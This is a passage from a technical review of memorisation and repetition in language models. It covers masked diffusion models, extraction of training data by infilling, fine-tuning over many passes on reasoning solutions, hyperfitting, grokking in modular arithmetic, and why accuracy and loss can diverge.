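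Von Arx and Dieudonné suggest that left-to-right copies all reinforce one view of the text, while new cuts spread the learning over many partial reconstructions. However, if the two cuts are equally likely to fall anywhere in an excerpt, both miss a given 132-token stretch about 94% of the time, so in most copies a tested passage and its prompt appeared in their usual order and only the wider context changed. The researchers could not trace each test passage to the exact forms the model had trained on, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

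They also tested the second model in the fill-in-the-middle format, again with 100 tokens of context in total. The model's perplexity on the missing passage was about 60 when all the context came after it and about 28 when all the context came before it. Replacing the true text before the gap with unrelated text almost eliminated recall, while replacing the text after it reduced recall much less. Although the model had been trained with context on both sides, it still recalled passages more easily from the text before them than from the text after them.

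### Prevention, delay and retrieval

Models can still memorise their training data when each repetition shows a different view of it. Favero and colleagues' masked model eventually reproduced passages of text8 with only a few wrong letters, and image diffusion models copy their training pictures even though every exposure adds fresh noise. When Ni and colleagues trained masked models for up to 1,000 passes, large enough models overfitted small enough datasets. Overfitting began earlier with larger models and later with larger datasets. *A Minimal Masked Diffusion Language Model as an Associative Memory* (2026) also treats masked models as prone to memorisation, and derives a storage capacity for a simple one.

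The evidence for delay is stronger. Masked models make about half as many predictions per pass, which would explain a twofold delay in overfitting, but at standard weight decay they kept improving for at least ten times as many passes. The fill-in-the-middle experiment also found a delay in copying, at least at low numbers of copies. It is still uncertain how far the delay in overfitting carries over to copying in masked models, because the comparisons on repeated data did not measure copying.

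How much training text a masked model reproduces also depends on how many steps it takes to generate. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, proved that filling in hidden words over more steps makes an exact copy more likely, provided that correct context never makes the remaining words harder to recover. Suppose a model must restore a first name and a surname. It gives each a probability of 50%, but is certain of the surname once it has the correct first name. It gets both right 25% of the time if it fills them in together, and 50% of the time if it fills in the first name before the surname. Fast generation, the main attraction of these models, therefore reduces copying without removing anything from the weights.

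*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) reports that, with a fixed number of visible tokens, verbatim recovery depended largely on whether those tokens included both ends of the passage. With randomly placed gaps, a fine-tuned eight-billion-parameter model restored 56% of the hidden tokens but only 0.37% of the passages in full. Most of the restored tokens were probably easy to guess from their neighbours.

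Tests for copying that were designed for left-to-right models can understate what a masked model has stored. Luo and colleagues found that masked models leaked much less personal information than left-to-right models when both received only the preceding text. Preceding text is the natural prompt for a left-to-right model, but it is only one of the many views a masked model trains on. Someone with access to the masked model could also supply the text that follows, or let the model fill in one word at a time.

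## Fine-tuning where repetition improves performance on new problems

Some fine-tuned language models keep getting better at new problems long after their held-out loss starts to rise, which is when developers usually stop training. They improve even while memorising almost all of their training data.

A model can memorise its fine-tuning data and still improve on new problems, because fine-tuning usually trains it on pairs of a prompt and a response and counts only the response tokens towards the loss. Even if the model gives every training response a probability near 1, its training loss does not determine what it does with a new prompt. By contrast, a model of whole pictures that fits its training set perfectly has no probability left for new pictures.

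### Worked solutions repeated many times

Developers teach language models to reason by fine-tuning them on worked solutions, which often come from a stronger model and can be thousands of tokens long. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, published in February 2026, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues asked whether a fixed number of training steps is better used on many solutions once or on a few solutions many times. They fine-tuned three pretrained models on sets of 200 to 51,200 solutions, for between 1 and 256 passes. Each step used one solution, so 128 passes over 400 solutions took as many steps as one pass over 51,200.

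The tests were two years of AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The table gives average accuracy after 51,200 steps. The last column gives the share of training tokens that Olmo3-7B ranked as the most likely next token, given the true preceding text.

| Passes | Solutions | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Training accuracy, Olmo3-7B |
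|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% | 75.7% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% | 84.1% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% | 92.2% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% | 98.0% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% | 100.0% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% | 100.0% |

Kopiczko and colleagues chose each model's learning rate for the single-pass run, so the comparison did not favour repetition. They recommend using training accuracy to decide when to stop, because scores stopped rising once a model predicted nearly every training token correctly. Training accuracy depended mainly on the number of passes and hardly at all on the size of the training set. But Qwen3-4B scored highest at 96.1% training accuracy and lower at 99.9%, so waiting for a complete fit can mean stopping too late.

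Olmo3-7B's scores rose as it memorised more of its training data, but it too gained nearly all its improvement before it could have recited whole solutions. At a training accuracy of 98%, a model that always picks its top token makes its first mistake after about 50 tokens on average, and the solutions are far longer.

Much of the improvement came from learning to finish. The models could write up to 30,000 tokens per answer, and an answer that was still unfinished at that point counted as wrong. Kopiczko and colleagues broke down Olmo3-7B's 792 attempts at GPQA questions:

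| Passes | Finished | Correct | Correct, as a share of finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 244 | 105 | 43.0% |
| 4 | 488 | 223 | 45.7% |
| 16 | 781 | 317 | 40.6% |

Reasoning may have changed even though the last column is flat, because the single-pass model may have finished mostly the easier questions. After 16 passes, the model finished 537 more answers than after one, and got 212 more right. The gain in correct answers is 39% of the gain in finished answers, well above the 25% expected from guessing.

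Fine-tuning also made the models forget some general knowledge, which Kopiczko and colleagues measured with MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. Training for many passes over 200 solutions caused less forgetting than training for the same number of steps on solutions used once.

More distinct examples can still help. Training for 16 passes on solutions written by an eight-billion-parameter model gave an average accuracy of 26.1% with 400 solutions and 35.5% with 1,600. When a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the solutions, the same increase in data made almost no difference (20.6% and 20.8%).

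An independent experiment agrees on both points. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 640 steps in three ways:

| Examples | Passes | Batch size | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 | 32 | 48.0% | 46.8% |
| 2,500 | 8 | 32 | 61.7% | 59.9% |
| 20,000 | 8 | 256 | 66.0% | 63.3% |

The third run processed eight times as many examples as the other two. Ren and colleagues also found that performance on coding and science often fell early in fine-tuning and recovered only with further passes, so a single pass can end before performance recovers. Scores dropped broadly again only under their most aggressive schedule, which combined 16 passes with a constant, high learning rate.

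### Where extra passes stop helping

Repetition does not help all fine-tuning. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied four tasks from customers of their company, Baseten. Held-out loss rose after about two passes, answer quality did not improve, and the models became worse at following general instructions. Adding fresh examples lowered the loss but did not raise the best number of passes much above two. These tasks may need less practice than writing solutions thousands of tokens long, but no experiment has compared the two kinds of data under the same settings.

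Results also depend on how much the test problems differ from the training problems. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, for one model trained on DNA problems, accuracy on problems like those in training rose from about 68% after one pass to 90% after 16. On problems from a different distribution, accuracy peaked at about 73% after two to four passes and fell to 68% by 32.

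Extra passes can also harm the next stage of training, which is often reinforcement learning. In this stage, a model attempts problems many times, and training makes successful attempts more likely. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) found that two passes over half the examples usually beat one pass over all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning. Before reinforcement learning, eight passes over the same data gave higher scores than two, but after it they gave lower scores.

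A model that puts most of its probability on one way to answer produces less varied attempts, which leaves reinforcement learning with less to select from. This drop in variety shows up in held-out loss but not in average accuracy. Kang and colleagues predicted performance after reinforcement learning much better from held-out loss and from the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts than from the score after fine-tuning.

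### Better long text from an overfitted model

Language models often repeat themselves in long texts under greedy decoding, where they always choose the most probable next token. Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon* that severe overfitting reduces this problem. They fine-tuned pretrained models for 20 passes over 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens each, until the training loss was close to zero, and called the procedure hyperfitting.

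To measure quality, they gave each model the first 32 tokens of 300 texts from Wikipedia, fiction and news. Human raters then compared the model's continuation with the original. The table shows how often the raters judged the model's text to be at least as good, for texts of 256 tokens.

| Model | Original, greedy | Original, random sampling | Hyperfitted, greedy | Hyperfitted, copying blocked |
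|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | 4.9% | 21.1% | 34.3% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek, 7 billion | 17.1% | 35.6% | 45.2% | 44.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 25.6% | 38.5% | 42.9% | 41.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 34.4% | not tested | 52.4% | not tested |

For the last column, if the five most recent tokens occurred in sequence in the training set, a filter prevented the model from continuing the passage. The filter hardly changed quality. Even without it, fewer than 2% of the generated texts shared more than ten consecutive tokens with the training set, although the longest match was 40 tokens.

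These results show that the models seldom recited their training passages when continuing other texts, but the models may still have stored those passages. A training loss near zero means that a model gives almost every token of a training passage a high probability, given the preceding tokens. If prompted with the opening of such a passage, the model would probably continue it word for word.

Held-out loss rose sharply. The eight-billion-parameter Llama model's perplexity on the 300 original texts rose from 13 to 103, because the model now assigned about three-quarters of the probability to a single token at each step, even when that token was wrong. In one example, a hyperfitted model assigned almost no probability to "Manchester", but once that word had appeared, it assigned 92.8% to "United". Neither word was in the 2,000 passages, so the association must have come from pretraining.

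Sharper probabilities alone cannot improve greedy text, because greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Lowering the temperature, for example, concentrates probability on the most likely tokens without changing their order. Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Temperature*, found that a hyperfitted TinyLlama model chose a different top token from the original model at 43% of steps. They tried to imitate this by giving a fixed boost to the tokens that hyperfitting had promoted most, but the text became more repetitive, which suggests that the reordering depends on context.

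The effect varies in strength. In a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, hyperfitting increased the variety of words but only reduced the share of repeated word pairs from 66% to 65%. Li and colleagues also point out that these measures do not test whether a text is coherent or true.

### Storing the answers first and learning the rule later

In delayed generalisation, or grokking, a small network first fits its training set and only much later solves new cases. A typical task is addition modulo 97, where sums wrap around after 96. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trained networks on 20% of the 9,409 possible pairs of numbers and notes that networks trained on larger shares learn to solve new pairs without the delay.

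In May 2026, Song and Ye explained the delay as a race between two kinds of learning, using division modulo a prime number *p*. They measured each separately. The memorisation time is the number of passes a network needs to fit random answers that carry as much information as the real ones. The generalisation time is the number of passes it needs to solve 99% of new division problems after training on half of all problems. Their fitted laws are

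memorisation time ≈ 2.94 exp(15.5 *f*)

generalisation time ≈ 8.02 × 10⁸ × p^(−0.452) × P^(−1.11)

where P is the number of parameters and *f* is again the share of capacity that the training answers would fill. (The constants in the first law differ from those given earlier because this fit used other runs.) For *p* = 113, the laws give these times:

| Parameters | Memorisation time, in passes | Generalisation time, in passes |
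|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 880 | 170 |
| 200,000 | 210 | 120 |
| 300,000 | 51 | 79 |
| 400,000 | 25 | 57 |

Larger networks take less time both to memorise the answers and to learn the rule, but memorisation speeds up more. The two smaller networks should learn the rule before they could memorise the answers, while the two larger ones should memorise the answers first and learn the rule after a delay.

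Across ten primes, the size at which the two measured times crossed correlated almost perfectly with the size at which grokking began, but it was typically about 48% higher. The generalisation time is also hard to measure cleanly, because a network may be memorising some of its training answers while it learns the rule.

The laws also predict that no network of any size will consistently grok when *p* is above about 168, because a larger prime gives the network more answers to memorise. Song and Ye found a few exceptions just above that value and none at 193, 197 or 199. More data therefore removes the delay by slowing memorisation, much as more training images postpone copying in image models.

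The race does not explain why a network that already fits every training answer goes on to learn the rule. Song and Ye cite one explanation, that a network can store answers quickly but needs large weights to do so, while the rule takes longer to learn but works with smaller weights. On this account, weight decay keeps pushing the network towards the rule. Hyperfitting uses no weight decay and improves text within a few passes, which is partly why Carlsson and colleagues treat it as a separate phenomenon.

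### The opposite order in image models

During training, image diffusion models usually produce new pictures first and copies of training pictures later. This order is not inherent to diffusion, since *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports the reverse, known as grokking. The study represented the numbers 0 to 22 with pictures of the letters A to W and trained a diffusion model to draw the letter for the sum of two numbers. For example, U and F stand for 20 and 5, and their sum, 25, wraps around to 2, which is C. The model drew the right letter for the training pairs long before it did so for new pairs.

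By then, the model had found a compact rule. It represented each number as an angle on a circle and added two numbers *a* and *b* by combining their angles:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

where w is a multiple of 2π/23. Sums that differ by 23 land on the same point of the circle, so the formula wraps around automatically. With 256 different pictures of each letter, the model reached 94% accuracy on new pairs, although only after the researchers had added an extra layer that sorted the pictures into letters before the arithmetic.

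Whether a model memorises or generalises first probably depends on how useful a partly learned rule is. A diffusion model can remove noise better as soon as it has learned the average face and how pixels vary together, and every training picture helps it learn these. In modular arithmetic, knowing the average answer doesn't help with any particular sum, so storing a few thousand short answers can lower the training loss sooner than learning a rule that works only once it is complete.

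Addition networks and image models also differ in what they can do after fitting the training set. A network that has stored half of an addition table can still learn the other half, because the right answers to new sums do not conflict with the stored ones. An image model that fits its training set perfectly can only copy it, and generating new pictures again would raise its training loss.

### Does repetition draw out abilities the model already has?

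Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repetition may bring out skills acquired in pretraining. Their evidence is that training on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones. After 16 passes over 400 solutions, Olmo3-7B scored 40.0% on AIME 2024 when the solutions were wrong and 37.3% when they were right. However, the wrong solutions probably came from harder problems, and a solution can contain many sound steps before it fails.

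Ren and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They fine-tuned models on long solutions to Countdown, a simple arithmetic game, and tested them on AIME 2024. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved from 14.7% to 41.7%. Fine-tuning it on short solutions to real mathematics problems raised its score only to 17.0%. Countdown could have taught the model to check its work and try another approach, though it can hardly have taught competition mathematics. InternLM2.5, a weaker model with 20 billion parameters, improved only from 1.7% to 2.3%, as expected if the game draws on skills that this model lacks.

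The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as divided. Some researchers report that fine-tuning increases the share of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts, which suggests new abilities. Olmo3-7B's share rose from 40% after one pass to 74% after 32 passes, but this measure counts unfinished attempts as failures, so a model that had only learned to finish would also improve.

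Existing ability also does not explain why repeated solutions work better than an equal number of fresh ones. Repetition may help by making a model more certain, which matters more in longer answers. If each token of a 5,000-token solution has a 0.02% chance of derailing it, 37% of solutions will finish without being derailed. Halving that chance raises the figure to 61%. Kopiczko and colleagues found that models became more certain with more passes, but they did not test whether this caused the improvement, and they call the cause an open problem.

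Pretraining cannot explain grokking, because the networks in these experiments start from random weights. They generalise because a compact rule generates the training answers. For *p* = 113, the answers carry about 43,000 bits, while the rule fits in a line of code. Long worked solutions have no single rule of this kind, but they share steps such as checking a result and stating a final answer.

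### Correct answers and accurate probabilities

Accuracy and loss can both rise because accuracy depends only on which answer the model rates most likely, while loss depends on how much probability it gives the right answer. Suppose a model answers ten yes-or-no questions. At first, it gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 on seven questions and 0.4 on three, so its accuracy is 70% and its average loss is 0.52. After more passes, it gives the right answer a probability of 0.999 on eight questions and 0.001 on two. Its accuracy is now 80%, but its average loss is 1.38, almost all of it from the two confident mistakes.

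The same thing happens in real classifiers. *Switchcraft* (2026) describes a system for choosing between AI models. Its classifier's held-out loss was lowest after four or five passes, but its F1 score kept improving slightly until at least the seventh. F1 can improve while loss worsens because it scores only the top answer, but it doesn't always do so, as the customer tasks of O'Neill and colleagues show.

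When the goal is to learn a density, a higher held-out loss is a worse result. The models fine-tuned on repeated solutions became better at solving problems but worse at predicting how other correct solutions are worded. The hyperfitted models wrote better text under greedy decoding but gave far too little probability to the many other ways a text could continue. Neither result is evidence that dozens of passes help a model match the underlying density.

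Grokking is closer to learning a density, because each sum has one right answer and the correct distribution puts all its probability on that answer. A network that becomes certain of the right answer to a new sum has therefore learned the distribution, not just the most probable answer. In the diffusion version, this applies only to the choice of letter. A C can be drawn in many ways, and the accuracy test would count an exact copy of a training picture as correct, so the test does not show whether the model learned how handwritten letters vary.
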